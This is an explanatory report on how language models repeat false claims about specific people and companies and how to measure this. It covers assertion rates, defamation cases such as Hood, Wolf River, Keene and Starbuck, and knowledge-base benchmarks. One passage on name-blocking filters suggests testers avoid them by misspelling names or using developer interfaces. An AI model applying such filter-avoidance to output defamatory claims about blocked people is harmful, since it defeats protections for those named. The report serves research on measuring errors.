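# Persistent false beliefs of language models about specific people and organizations, and how to find them at scale

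## What a persistent false belief about a person or organization is

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will describe almost any person, company or association that a user names. These descriptions contain false statements, some of which recur across conversations. A false statement that recurs this way is a persistent false claim or, more loosely, a false belief of the model.

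In a hypothetical case, twenty people, each in a new conversation, ask a model about an obscure accountant. The model names a different employer in every answer, but in nineteen of the twenty it also reports a nonexistent fraud conviction. The claim about the conviction is a persistent false belief, rather than an ordinary mistake like the employers, because the model repeats it across conversations.

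The wrong employer is a chance error. The model has no settled answer, so it produces a plausible one, and anyone who asks twice will notice that the answer changes. The model repeats the false claim about the conviction when asked again, which makes the claim seem confirmed.

Chance errors are easy to produce. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Guesses about a birthday vary because there are 364 wrong dates to choose from. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two matching wrong answers about whether someone was convicted would be weak evidence of a persistent false belief. Nineteen wrong answers in twenty would be much stronger evidence, because a fair coin tossed twenty times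 lands heads at least nineteen times only about once in 50,000 attempts.

### Where the variation comes from

A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. This drawing is called sampling. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how adventurous it is:

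$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature evens out the probabilities of the possible next tokens, and a low one concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that answers can still vary because the number of requests a machine processes together changes with the load on the provider's servers (quoted in Willison 2025).

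A test for persistence should sample at the temperature that ordinary users get, because temperature 0 hides the difference between a guess and a settled answer. Suppose a model gives one employer a 12% chance and a dozen others slightly less each. At temperature 0, it will name the first employer nearly every time, even though that answer is a guess. Testers cannot always choose the temperature. The developer documentation for Kimi, a Chinese model family, lists it as fixed for some models.

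Answers also vary with whether the model uses web search. A closed-book answer comes from the model's trained parameters alone. For a search-backed answer, the software first fetches web pages and adds their text to the model's input. The same false sentence can arise either way. A closed-book error lasts until the developer changes the model, but a search-backed error can appear or disappear overnight when somebody publishes or corrects a page. To find out which kind of error the accountant faces, a tester has to ask the questions with search off and again with search on.

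### Claims, evidence and obscure names

To count claims, a tester has to split answers into pieces, usually triples. A triple is a claim written as subject, relation and object, such as (the accountant, convicted of, fraud). A knowledge base is a database of triples, such as Wikidata, a volunteer-edited sister project of Wikipedia.

Checking thousands of triples by hand is expensive, so researchers often use a judge model, a language model that decides whether some evidence supports a claim. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) had their judge decide whether the passages entail the triple, contradict it, or leave it open. The judge agreed with human raters on 80% of a sample of 200 triples. That is good enough for comparing models but rather poor for deciding whether a chatbot has defamed a particular person. The third option is also a problem. The judge would almost certainly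 choose it for a false claim that an accountant was convicted of fraud, since hardly anybody publishes a page stating that a particular accountant has no criminal record.

The accountant is a long-tail entity, meaning that little text about her exists and a model's training text contains little or none of it. Most people and companies are long-tail entities too. Kalai and colleagues give a statistical reason to expect errors about them. When facts are arbitrary and follow no pattern, as birthdays do, a model that has finished only its first stage of training should have an error rate at least as high as the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This bound applies to the number of errors and can't be used to predict whether the model will make the same error tomorrow.

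### The assertion rate

The assertion rate puts a number on persistence. It is the probability that a fresh conversation, drawn from a stated set of prompts, contains the claim. If the set gives prompt $p$ the weight $w(p)$, the assertion rate of claim $c$ is

$$A(c) = \sum_p w(p)\,\Pr(\text{the answer to } p \text{ asserts } c)$$

An answer counts only if it asserts the false claim. If a model replies that it found no record of a fraud conviction, it has mentioned the conviction without asserting it, but a simple keyword count would wrongly include that reply.

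In the opening example the estimate is 19/20, or 95%. With only twenty conversations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to just under 100%.

The assertion rate depends on the prompts and their weights as well as the claim. In a variation of the example, the conviction appears in 95% of answers to "Has this person been involved in any lawsuits?" but in only 2% of answers to "Who is this person?" With equal weights on the two questions, the assertion rate is 48.5%. If one user in twenty asks about lawsuits and the rest ask the general question, it is under 7%. The lower rate estimates how often the public will encounter the claim, but for an employer running a background check, the relevant rate is 95%. A tester who asks only the general question will probably miss the claim.

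Some prompts supply the falsehood themselves. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe famous meetings between people whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. Several of the older models they tested described the meetings as if they had happened. A model that accepts a false premise is suggestible, which is a different fault from stating the falsehood unprompted. Questions such as "Why did the accountant commit fraud?" therefore need a separate prompt set and a separate error rate.

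A model's assertions depend on its settings as well as on the wording of the prompt. When Giordano and Razniewski asked Claude Opus 4.6 for everything it knew about each of 500 entities, it returned nothing for 90 of them at low reasoning effort and for 15 at high effort. The average number of triples per entity rose from 11 to 23. A false claim can therefore appear because a setting changed, so an assertion rate should be reported with the model version, search setting and reasoning effort.

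A persistent false claim is a false statement about an entity that a model repeats across fresh conversations and differently worded prompts, meaning that its assertion rate is high over a prompt set that contains several wordings. A rate of nineteen in twenty clearly qualifies and one in twenty clearly does not, but six in twenty is arguable. The threshold is a matter of convention, so researchers have to state the one they use.

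### Four sorts of false claim

Persistent false claims can be invented, conflated, outdated or copied. Each kind leaves different traces, so it helps to know which kind a search is meant to find.

An invented claim has no source in the training text. Ravichander and colleagues describe cases where the training data held neither the correct fact nor the incorrect one and the model over-generalized. They also found cases, such as the colleges US senators attended, where models gave wrong answers even though a standard training corpus contained Wikipedia articles with the right ones. Giordano and Razniewski made up 100 entities and asked three models about them. GPT-5.4 made factual claims about 22 of them, and Llama 4 Scout made claims about 91. These counts don't show whether the models would repeat the same claims in a second conversation.

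A conflated claim attaches true facts about one entity to another, often a namesake. For example, a model may say that an accountant was convicted of fraud when the person convicted was a different accountant with the same name. The hallucination taxonomy in *HAD* (2025) likewise treats confusion between individuals separately from fabrication. Conflated claims easily mislead checkers, because a web search for the name will return results that seem to confirm them.

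Some false beliefs are outdated claims that were once true. For example, a model may keep naming a charity's former director because its training text ends before the director left. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) plants some false facts about events after this knowledge cutoff, where nothing in the training data contradicts them. Whether a claim is false also depends on the time it refers to, since "was director in 2023" may be true even if "is director" is false.

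A copied claim comes from a false source, such as a satirical article about the accountant, or from a true source that the model takes out of context, such as a court report in which she appears as a witness. The links in a search-backed answer may show the source. To find the source of a closed-book answer, somebody has to search the training text, which most developers do not publish. Ravichander and colleagues tried to trace software packages that eight models had made up. Only one of those models had publicly disclosed training data, so they searched stand-in collections for the others.

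These kinds can overlap. If a local newspaper once mixed up the two accountants and the model learned from the article, the claim is a conflation copied from the newspaper.

### What a claim can persist across

The easiest test is to ask the same question repeatedly. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "self-consistent error" for a wrong answer that recurs with the same meaning in every sample. Rewording the question is a harder test, because a claim may depend on a single phrase in it. New sessions matter because earlier turns can introduce or remove a claim. A model by itself has no memory of earlier conversations, but some chatbots save notes about their users, so a tester has to switch that feature off.

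Testing a belief across languages or models is a stricter test of persistence than repeating the same run. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini list facts about ancient Babylon, then about every name in the list, and so on until no new names appeared. They then compared the names from different runs. Between runs with identical settings, 58% of names had a close match, and raising the temperature from 0 to 1 barely changed this (57%). The figure was 50% across different models and 22% across ten languages, though part of the drop across languages may come from the different similarity measure that a multilingual comparison needs. In the runs with identical settings, names missing from Wikidata matched less often (49%) than the best-documented quarter of names (72%). These figures describe which names come up, whether true or false,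 and the experiment did not vary the wording of the prompt. They do suggest that a claim found in English needs to be tested again in other languages.

Persistent errors seem to be fairly specific to each model. Tan and colleagues found that, of the trivia and science questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. If a false claim about the accountant does recur in another developer's model, it is therefore worth looking for a common source. Successive versions of one model are more closely related than these two models, so the 9.6% is a poor guide to whether an update will remove a claim. Providers also change or withdraw models without much notice, so an assertion rate can go out of date.

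### Whether this is belief

Philosophers disagree over whether a language model believes anything, and the answer affects what a test should measure. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for belief inside the network. On their account an internal representation counts as belief-like to the degree that it meets four criteria:

- accuracy: it is mostly right on matters where the model ought to be right;
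- coherence: it is logically consistent and survives rewording;
- uniformity: it works the same way across subjects;
- use: the model draws on it when producing text.

They doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs. Economists find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model gains nothing from winning. Identifying beliefs from inside the network is also difficult. In earlier work, they tested detectors that had scored above 80% on simple facts, and accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

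On the rival, interpretationist view, a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026) applied this view in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in each of three domains, for example whether a patient has kidney disease. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time for the most capable models, and much less often for weaker ones. This is decent support for describing models as having beliefs, although the test covered judgments under uncertainty, not biographical facts.

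Slocum and colleagues treat belief as a matter of depth, and one of their results should caution both camps. They trained a model on a false law of gravity, and it used the law to solve physics problems. Yet when asked to criticize a text that stated the law, the model could identify it as false.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, call a wrong answer a delusion when the model's confidence in it exceeds its average confidence in correct answers. The share of errors that meet this definition depends on how confidence is measured. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, 20% of errors were delusions when they measured confidence by agreement between samples, and as many as 69% when they asked the model how sure it was.

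The accountant is harmed by the false sentence that strangers read, and we can measure how often a model produces it without knowing what goes on inside the network. This report therefore uses "false belief" to mean a false claim that persists in a model's output. Giordano and Razniewski make the same choice when they write about what models know.

### The steps of a search

Nobody knows in advance to ask about the accountant or about fraud. Any search for claims like this one requires five steps and can fail at each.

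1. Choose entities. The list from which a test draws them is its sampling frame. The 10,000 "random" entities in *Beyond Questions* all have a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters, so the accountant could never have been among them.
2. Elicit claims, which means prompting the model so that it states what it takes to be true. Narrow questions find only what they ask about, and a broad request may never bring up the lawsuit.
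3. Check each claim against evidence, and keep "false" apart from "no evidence found".
4. Test persistence with fresh conversations and new wordings, and report the assertion rate together with its prompts.
5. Estimate what the search missed. Its coverage is the share of the relevant entities, kinds of claim or existing errors that it reached. Without an estimate of coverage, a search that finds nothing may mean that the model is accurate, or that nobody asked about the accountant.

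## What people and companies found when chatbots described them

The simplest way to find a chatbot's false claim about someone is to wait until that person comes across it, because they can recognize the error without a database. If they complain or sue, they also leave a record that researchers can use, since courts expect the exact words, the date and preferably a screenshot.

Most of these records contain only one side's account. In the early stages of an American lawsuit, the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would be enough to win. A plaintiff who gets past that stage has not yet proved what the chatbot wrote or how often it wrote it.

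### Cases with little evidence of repetition

In 2023 members of the public told Brian Hood, the mayor of an Australian shire, that ChatGPT described him as having gone to prison for bribery. Hood was actually the whistleblower in a bribery scandal involving a banknote-printing company, and he never faced charges. His lawyers threatened to sue OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer. He dropped the matter in 2024, after a newer version stopped making the claim.

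A journalist gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT said that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, was accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group, although the lawsuit had nothing to do with him. When the journalist asked for the relevant passage, ChatGPT invented one. The exchange counts as one observation rather than two, because the model wrote its second answer as a continuation of a conversation that already contained the first.

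Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons, but gave his home town and number of children correctly. The privacy organization noyb searched newspaper archives for a crime that might explain the mix-up and found none, so ChatGPT probably invented the story. noyb complained to the Norwegian data protection authority in March 2025. By then ChatGPT had begun to search the web for people's names and no longer produced the story.

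Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on the social network X. On 6 August 2025 it listed German organizations that it called heavily dependent on state funding, and its entry for the campaigning association Campact mentioned a high share of federal money. Grok cited a news programme and "Bundestag reports" as sources but named no particular item. Campact noticed because the thread was public, according to *Campact v. XAI* by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Campact denies receiving any government money, directly or indirectly.

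On 23 September 2025, the Hamburg regional court issued a preliminary injunction under which xAI faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats the claim about Campact (LG Hamburg, 2025). The court treated the claim as untrue for the purposes of the proceedings, without examining Campact's accounts. Because the claim was damaging, German law required xAI to support it, and xAI offered nothing on the point when given the chance to respond. A fact-checker could apply the same rule to claims such as the accountant's fraud conviction, which no web page is likely to contradict. This would wrongly mark some true claims as false, because their evidence is not online.

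The post was still online when the court ruled, but it records only one answer. Nobody reports having asked Grok again, so the case can't be used to estimate an assertion rate. The cause is also unclear. Grok may have invented the funding, or applied to Campact what it had just written about the environmental groups higher in the list. The legal database that carries the order lists its finality as unknown.

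### How accurate pages produce a false answer

The better evidence of repetition comes from Google's AI Overviews, which are summaries of web pages that a language model writes and Google shows above the ordinary search links. In September 2024, employees of Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, read in an overview that the state's attorney general was suing the company. The attorney general had never sued it. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that sales staff noticed customers cancelling contracts late that year, and that former customers explained they had read about the lawsuit on Google.

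Wolf River Electric's complaint in *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025) reproduces Google's AI overviews for five differently worded searches. One search appears twice, with two different answers.

| Search | The lawsuit according to the overview |
|---|---|
| Wolf River Electric lawsuit | under way, no date given |
| the same search, another copy | filed in 2022 against Wolf River and other solar companies |
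| … lawsuit Minnesota settlement | filed against lenders, "including Wolf River Electric"; over $300,000 returned to consumers |
| … lawsuit update today | filed by April 2022 and still under way |
| … company legit lawsuit | filed, no date given |
| … sued by attorney general | filed in March 2024 against lenders, again including Wolf River |

The claim that the attorney general sued Wolf River appears in all six answers, but the date and the supposed offence change. This resembles the accountant's case, where the conviction stayed the same and the employers varied. Comparing whole answers would show six different stories, but splitting them into triples would show (attorney general, sued, Wolf River) in every one.

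The shifting dates also suggest where the claim came from. Minnesota's attorney general sued several solar sales companies in April 2022 and solar lenders in March 2024. The first overview cited four pages: a newspaper article about hidden fees, a customer review, the attorney general's 2022 notice, and a radio station's report of that lawsuit. Wolf River says that the notice lists ten parties and the radio report lists several companies, but that neither mentions Wolf River. So the overview seems to have combined two facts, that the attorney general sued solar companies in Minnesota and that Wolf River is a solar company in Minnesota, into the false claim that the attorney general sued Wolf River.

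This kind of conflation is hard to catch because the links lead to a real lawsuit in the right state and industry. A suspicious reader who follows them, or a judge model that checks the claim against the same pages, has to see that a name is missing. Luckily, the notice lists ten names, which comes close to contradicting the claim outright.

All five searches contain "lawsuit" or "sued", so the complaint doesn't show what people saw when they typed only the company's name. But Wolf River says that Google's search box suggested these phrases. Google says its suggestions reflect what other people have searched for, so searches by customers alarmed by an overview may have kept those suggestions appearing, which would have led more people to the overview. In the assertion rate, the suggestions increase the weight $w(p)$ of the prompts that bring up the claim.

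Wolf River sued in March 2025 and listed individual customers, one of whom ended a $150,000 contract that month. It put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. A federal judge returned the case to Minnesota state court in January 2026 because Google had missed a deadline, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). The legal blog describes the case as considerably stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of lost business.

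Two affiliated publishers in Munich had a similar experience when a search on 20 January 2026 for the name of their online shop and the German word for "scam" produced an overview that began with "Yes". The overview attributed subscription traps to the shop and linked the shop to a firm with a similar name. Six days later, the same search produced another "Yes" and the same connection to the firm, this time with a story about invoices after phone calls that had never happened. The publishers described the answer to a third search, on 10 February, as similar in its main points.

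In its judgment of 28 May 2026, the Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026) traced much of this to an article in which a law firm warned about the other company but did not mention the publishers. Google argued that real customers had complained online about the publishers' subscriptions and service, but none of those reviews connected the publishers to the other company. The overview had combined the two companies' troubles and attributed them to a single company that supposedly traded under many names.

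The case of James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, has the longest interval between repetitions. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) summarizes his allegations. In May 2025, AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence, at one point for murdering three women. A search about his net worth returned the reply that the name "refers to a criminal". Keene complained that month, and he says Google apologized privately for an unknown error. On 15 June 2026, an overview again described him as serving a life sentence, this time in Butner, North Carolina.

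The mention of Butner strongly suggests that Keene was confused with Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer who is serving life there. The television series *Black Bird* tells how Keene befriended Hall in prison for the FBI, and pages about one man nearly always mention the other. Keene also names other people who, he says, saw the same or similar results, which makes it less likely that his own search history produced them. His evidence does not show whether the claim disappeared and returned or was there all along. Part of his suit survived a motion to dismiss in September 2026, and he filed an amended complaint in October.

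### Twenty-two statements about Robby Starbuck

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta after its chatbot falsely stated that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He dropped the case after a settlement under which he advises Meta on political bias in its AI (Claims Journal, 2026). He also sued Google. That suit continues, and it contains the closest thing to a log of outputs in any of these cases.

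Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge's ruling on Google's motion to dismiss, lists 22 statements that Google's AI products allegedly made between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Starbuck calls all of them fabrications, and Google does not argue that any is true. Sorting them by content gives a mixed picture:

- The claim that he was involved in the Capitol riot appears on four dates within two weeks: 15, 20, 21 and 27 August.
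- Nine statements on six dates accuse him of sexual misconduct, but the details differ. One mentions at least eight women, others a youth group, the music industry or adult films.
- Several accusations appear once. In one of them he shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment.

The riot claim is the strongest candidate for a persistent false belief. Meta's chatbot had made it too, which hints at a common source. The misconduct claims are harder to classify because the general claim that women have accused Starbuck of sexual assault recurs, but the particular stories mostly do not. Testers have to decide how much detail a claim includes before they count, because afterwards it is easy to pick the version that gives the answer they want.

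The 22 hits also can't be converted to a rate, because the ruling doesn't give the number of questions Starbuck asked, which could have been 30 or 3,000. It doesn't give their wording either. It uses "Google AI" for several products, so the four riot claims may have come from different models.

Starbuck says that Google's AI generated a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. The judge accepted this as possible, because at this stage the court must draw inferences in the plaintiff's favour. The statement is close to worthless as evidence, because language models readily produce exact figures about information they can't access, and Google's AI probably couldn't access the number of people who had read something about Starbuck.

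### The cases compared

| Subject and product | Likely cause | Repetition on record | State of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hood, ChatGPT | conflation of whistleblower and culprits | several people noticed; no log | dropped in 2024 |
| Walters, ChatGPT | invention | one conversation | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Holmen, ChatGPT | invention around true details | one conversation | complaint filed in March 2025 |
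| Campact, Grok | unclear | one public post | injunction in September 2025 |
| Wolf River, AI Overviews | misread search results, conflation | six answers to five searches | in state court since January 2026 |
| Munich publishers, AI Overviews | misread search results, conflation | three dates, one after notice | injunction in May 2026; Google said it would appeal |
| Keene, AI Overviews | misread search results, probably conflation | May 2025 and June 2026 | amended complaint in October 2026 |
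| Starbuck, Google's AI | apparently invention | riot claim on four dates | motion to dismiss failed in July 2026 |
| Starbuck, Meta's chatbot | unclear | same riot claim as Google's AI | dropped after a settlement |

There is good evidence that the errors recurred in the three cases with misread search results. A plausible explanation is that the software fetches much the same pages each time, so the model can combine them wrongly again. The model might never make the error without web search, but the published records don't show that anyone repeated the questions with search switched off.

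### What the providers say in their defence

In court, providers rely heavily on the warnings on their products. In January 2026, Google told the judge in Keene's case that, given the disclaimers, ordinary users would not believe AI Overviews convey facts (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026). This argument worked for OpenAI against Walters, but only after an expert testified about the warnings users saw. In Starbuck's case, Adams would not yet consider Google's disclaimers because nobody had put them in evidence.

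The German courts were less receptive. LG München I held that an overview is a complete statement that readers can understand on its own, and that their being able to disprove it through further research does not excuse it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. LG Hamburg noted that Grok describes its own statements as based on facts, which leads users to give them more weight.

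A second defence is that nobody believed the output. Google told the Delaware court that Starbuck had failed "to name a single person who was actually misled" (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s AI defamation lawsuit*). The journalist in Walters' case did not believe what he read, which helped OpenAI. Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. Starbuck mentions two people who approached him about such claims but does not name them, and his lawyer conceded that finding them may become a problem. Wolf River is in a much better position because customers gave the false claim about a lawsuit as their reason for leaving.

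Whether readers believed a false claim matters for damages, but it has little bearing on whether a model makes the claim persistently. A model could repeat a falsehood in every conversation even if no reader believed it. The third defence, that the plaintiff provoked the output, is directly relevant to measuring persistence. Brittain reports that Google argued Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate. Starbuck's lawyer called the argument false and said it was victim blaming, and the judge left the question for later.

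Google has a point in principle. Starbuck complained, for example, that its earlier chatbot Bard would argue for his execution when asked to, but this shows only that the model is suggestible. Someone other than the plaintiff could settle such a dispute by asking neutral questions in fresh sessions and publishing all the answers, including the harmless ones. None of the plaintiffs appears to have arranged this. They had no reason to, since only the defamatory answers would help their lawsuits.

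American law does, however, give weight to evidence that false outputs continued after the company was told about them. A public figure suing for defamation has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the people responsible knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the possibility. Walters lost partly because he could not show that anyone at OpenAI had a way of knowing. Starbuck and Keene therefore stress that they told Google about the errors and that the outputs continued. Starbuck's two letters to Google's legal department, dated 31 July and 12 August 2025, came before all 22 statements. Their contents are not on the public record, so it is unclear whether Google had notice of the riot claim in particular.

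### What happens after a complaint

Providers have responded to complaints by changing answers or by blocking them. In the Munich case, the publishers first wrote to an address that could not process complaints, then had to submit the same complaint through an online form. About three weeks later, Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment, the search produced different overviews that included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious firm. Google argued that because the old text was gone, there was no longer a danger of repetition.

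LG München I disagreed. It observed that the overviews vary and that the disputed versions were not appearing "at least at present", and Google had given no binding promise, backed by a penalty, to keep them from reappearing. This was a legal judgment about risk, but there are also statistical reasons to agree with it. If an overview makes a claim in 10% of searches, somebody who checks five times has a 59% chance of never seeing it. Keene's experience also suggests that an apology and some months of quiet prove little. Google said in a press statement, reported by Connor for Deutsche Welle, that the vast majority of its overviews are accurate, and it announced an appeal.

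In late 2024 users discovered that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever a reply was about to contain certain names, including Brian Hood's. Blocking a name also affects everyone else who has it. OpenAI had earlier told a person whom noyb represented that it could not correct a wrong date of birth in ChatGPT and could only stop the chatbot from providing any information about that person.

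To see why a block leaves the underlying problem untouched, consider where it sits. The model writes its reply from its parameters, then a separate program looks for a forbidden name and stops the reply if it finds one. The parameters stay as they were. If the model makes claim $c$ at the rate $A(c)$ and the filter intercepts a share $b$ of the replies that contain it, users see it at the rate

$$A_{\text{seen}}(c) = (1-b)\,A(c)$$

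If the filter is perfect, $b$ is 1 and users never see the claim, whether the model would make it in 1% of conversations or 95%. A tester who gets twenty error messages therefore learns about $b$ but nothing about $A(c)$. To learn more, the tester needs to avoid the filter, which might be possible by using the developer interface or another product with the same model, misspelling the name, or replacing it with a description such as "the accountant who runs the office on Mill Street".

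According to Starbuck's complaint, Meta responded to his first objections by keeping his name out of the chatbot's written answers, but the voice version kept making the false claims. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, publicly apologized and admitted that the fix had not addressed the underlying problem.

Adding web search can hide a claim in the same way. After ChatGPT began looking people up online, its answers about Holmen depended on the pages it found, many of which were by then about his complaint. Those answers don't show whether the model would still call him a murderer with search turned off.

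### Asking volunteers

Researchers can recruit people to check what a model says about them, without waiting for someone to be harmed. The Language Model Privacy Probe (LMP2), for example, lets people find out what models associate with their names.

The tool comes from research on privacy, where the danger is that a model has too much information about people. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the same field, distinguishes what a model has memorized from what an agent (a model that can use tools such as web search) can piece together from public pages. Most of the paper concerns the agent, which starts with little more than a name and an employer. The agent's accuracy doesn't show how accurate closed-book answers are, because it looks up the person first.

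The main advantage of using volunteers to study false beliefs is that the researchers know how many people they asked about and how many answers were correct, wrong or refusals. They need to report accuracy and refusals together. In a made-up example, thirty volunteers each check ten questions. One model answers 40 of the 300 questions and gets 32 right, an accuracy of 80%. Another answers all 300 and gets 180 right, an accuracy of 60%. The second model's accuracy is only somewhat lower, but it made 120 false statements, while the first made eight.

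Some correct answers should also count for less, because a model can often predict a person's sex or first language from the name alone. One way to correct for this is to ask the model the same questions about invented names of a similar kind and see how specific its answers remain. Another is to check the model's answers about one volunteer against a different volunteer's life, since an answer that fits both equally well contains little information specific to either.

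A single round of answers would still mix guesses with persistent claims, so it seems better to collect perhaps ten answers to each question first and ask the volunteers to check only the claims that recur. This also spares them from marking hundreds of chance errors. They would need the option to answer "I don't know", because people are not always sure what a former employer's website says about them, and some might prefer not to confirm an embarrassing truth.

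Using academics as volunteers limits the result. They are convenient to recruit, but a model can learn about them more easily than about a shop owner or a nurse, because they publish under their own names and usually have a university web page. The sample would also be small. Even if none of thirty volunteers found a serious false claim, the true share of similar people with such a claim could still be nearly one in ten.

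### Who is missing from the record

People and companies can supply evidence about themselves that exists nowhere else. In Munich, the court accepted a sworn statement that the publishers had no connection with the other firm. Starbuck knows that the ex-wife mentioned in two of the outputs does not exist. Searching a knowledge base would not have produced either fact, and when little has been written about a person or company, their own word may be the only check available.

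People and companies can't act on a false description until somebody tells them about it. Wolf River learned why it was losing customers because some of them explained, but others may have left without saying why. An employer who reads about the accountant's invented conviction will probably just hire another applicant. Unless developers find that answer when they test for defamation of private people, nobody may ever look at it again.

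Even people who find out rarely sue. PPC Land counted at least six AI defamation suits in the United States over two years, when hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots. Whether someone sues depends on legal fees, their persistence and how shocking the claim is. A wrong university degree does not interest a lawyer, although a model may repeat it as reliably as a false murder accusation. The cases show that damaging false claims can recur for months, but they can't be used to estimate how many people are the subject of one.

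## Testing models with questions drawn from knowledge bases

Complaints reveal some of a model's false claims, but not how often the model is wrong. To measure that, testers need many questions and the correct answer to each. They can get both from a knowledge base by hiding the object of a triple and asking the model for it.

### From triple to score

*Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (He, Wang and Wang, 2024) gives the example of the triple (Binary, author, Michael Crichton), which refers to a 1972 thriller. A template for the relation "author" turns the triple into "Who is the author of Binary?", and the same template works for every other book in the database. A tester can therefore draw 10,000 triples at random and turn them into questions within minutes.

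Marking the answers takes more care, because a correct answer may not use the expected name. Michael Crichton published *Binary* under the pen name John Lange, so a program that looks only for "Michael Crichton" would mark "John Lange" wrong. Wikidata stores alternative names for many entries, and the program should accept any of them. A judge model can mark answers that aren't on any list of names, such as "the man who wrote *Jurassic Park*".

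Some questions have several correct answers. Michael Crichton married five times, so "Who was Michael Crichton's wife?" has five. When He and colleagues prepared their data, they kept one answer at random wherever Wikidata listed several. A test built that way would reject four of the five wives. *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (Veseli, Singhania and colleagues, 2023) instead collected every valid answer and accepted any of them.

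The right answer can also depend on the date. In 1995 Crichton's wife was the actress Anne-Marie Martin, but they later divorced. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) handles this by using only facts that never change or questions that contain the date, such as "Who was the US president in 1995?" SimpleQA, an older fixed set of questions for comparing models, also requires answers that stay the same, according to *HalluLens* (2025). This rule keeps the answer key correct for years, but a test without questions about the present can't detect outdated beliefs, such as when a model still names a charity's former director as the current one.

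Each answer is then marked as correct, wrong or abstained. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) gives rules for borderline cases. A hesitant answer counts as an attempt if it settles on one candidate. Listing several candidates without choosing one counts as an abstention, so a model can't score by naming many candidates. For numbers, the answer key gives an accepted range, such as 8,199 to 8,365 when the stored answer is 8,282 volunteers.

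The judge model grades only the part of an answer that addresses the question and ignores the rest unless it contradicts the stored answer. If someone asks a model where an accountant went to university, and it names the right university but falsely adds that she has a fraud conviction, the judge model still scores the answer as correct.

### What the early tests showed about popularity

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) introduced LAMA, the first well-known test of this kind. Models of that time filled in blanks, so LAMA turned each triple into a statement with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checked how highly the model ranked the right word. *CoLAKE* (2020) later reported that Google's BERT ranked the right word first for 32.5% of the facts in a part of LAMA that covers 41 relations, but for only 11.4% in another part. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021)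 explains that this second part covers where and when people were born and where they died.

LAMA's main part uses only subjects that have a Wikipedia page. To find out how much this raised the models' scores, Veseli and colleagues drew almost four million triples at random from Wikidata for the same 41 relations. They sorted BERT's answers from most to least confident and measured what share of the facts it recovered before its accuracy dropped below 90%. For the headquarters of organizations, the share was 52% on LAMA and 4% on the random sample. For the makers of products, it was 86% and 3%. The difference was much smaller for native languages (68% and 61%), presumably because there are few to choose from and a person's name often indicates the language.

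Popularity explains only part of the drop. BERT could fill a blank with only one token, and LAMA had left out longer answers. Veseli and colleagues included questions with longer answers, which make up nearly half of the random sample. BERT could not answer those questions correctly, however famous the subject was.

Two benchmarks from 2023 measured how accuracy varies with a subject's popularity. PopQA, by Mallen and colleagues, has about 14,000 questions made from Wikidata triples and uses Wikipedia page views to measure each subject's popularity. Accuracy rose with page views, and making a model larger helped much more with popular subjects than with obscure ones. Head-to-Tail sorted its facts into popular, middling and obscure groups, and accuracy fell from each group to the next.

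An experiment by He and colleagues suggests that absence from the training data only partly explains why models do worse on obscure facts. They trained four models on 46 million Wikidata triples and then asked for the missing objects, so every answer was in the training data. The best model recalled most of them, but all four still did better on entities that appear in many triples than on entities that appear in few. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys the later research and reports that accuracy falls more than proportionally as facts get rarer.

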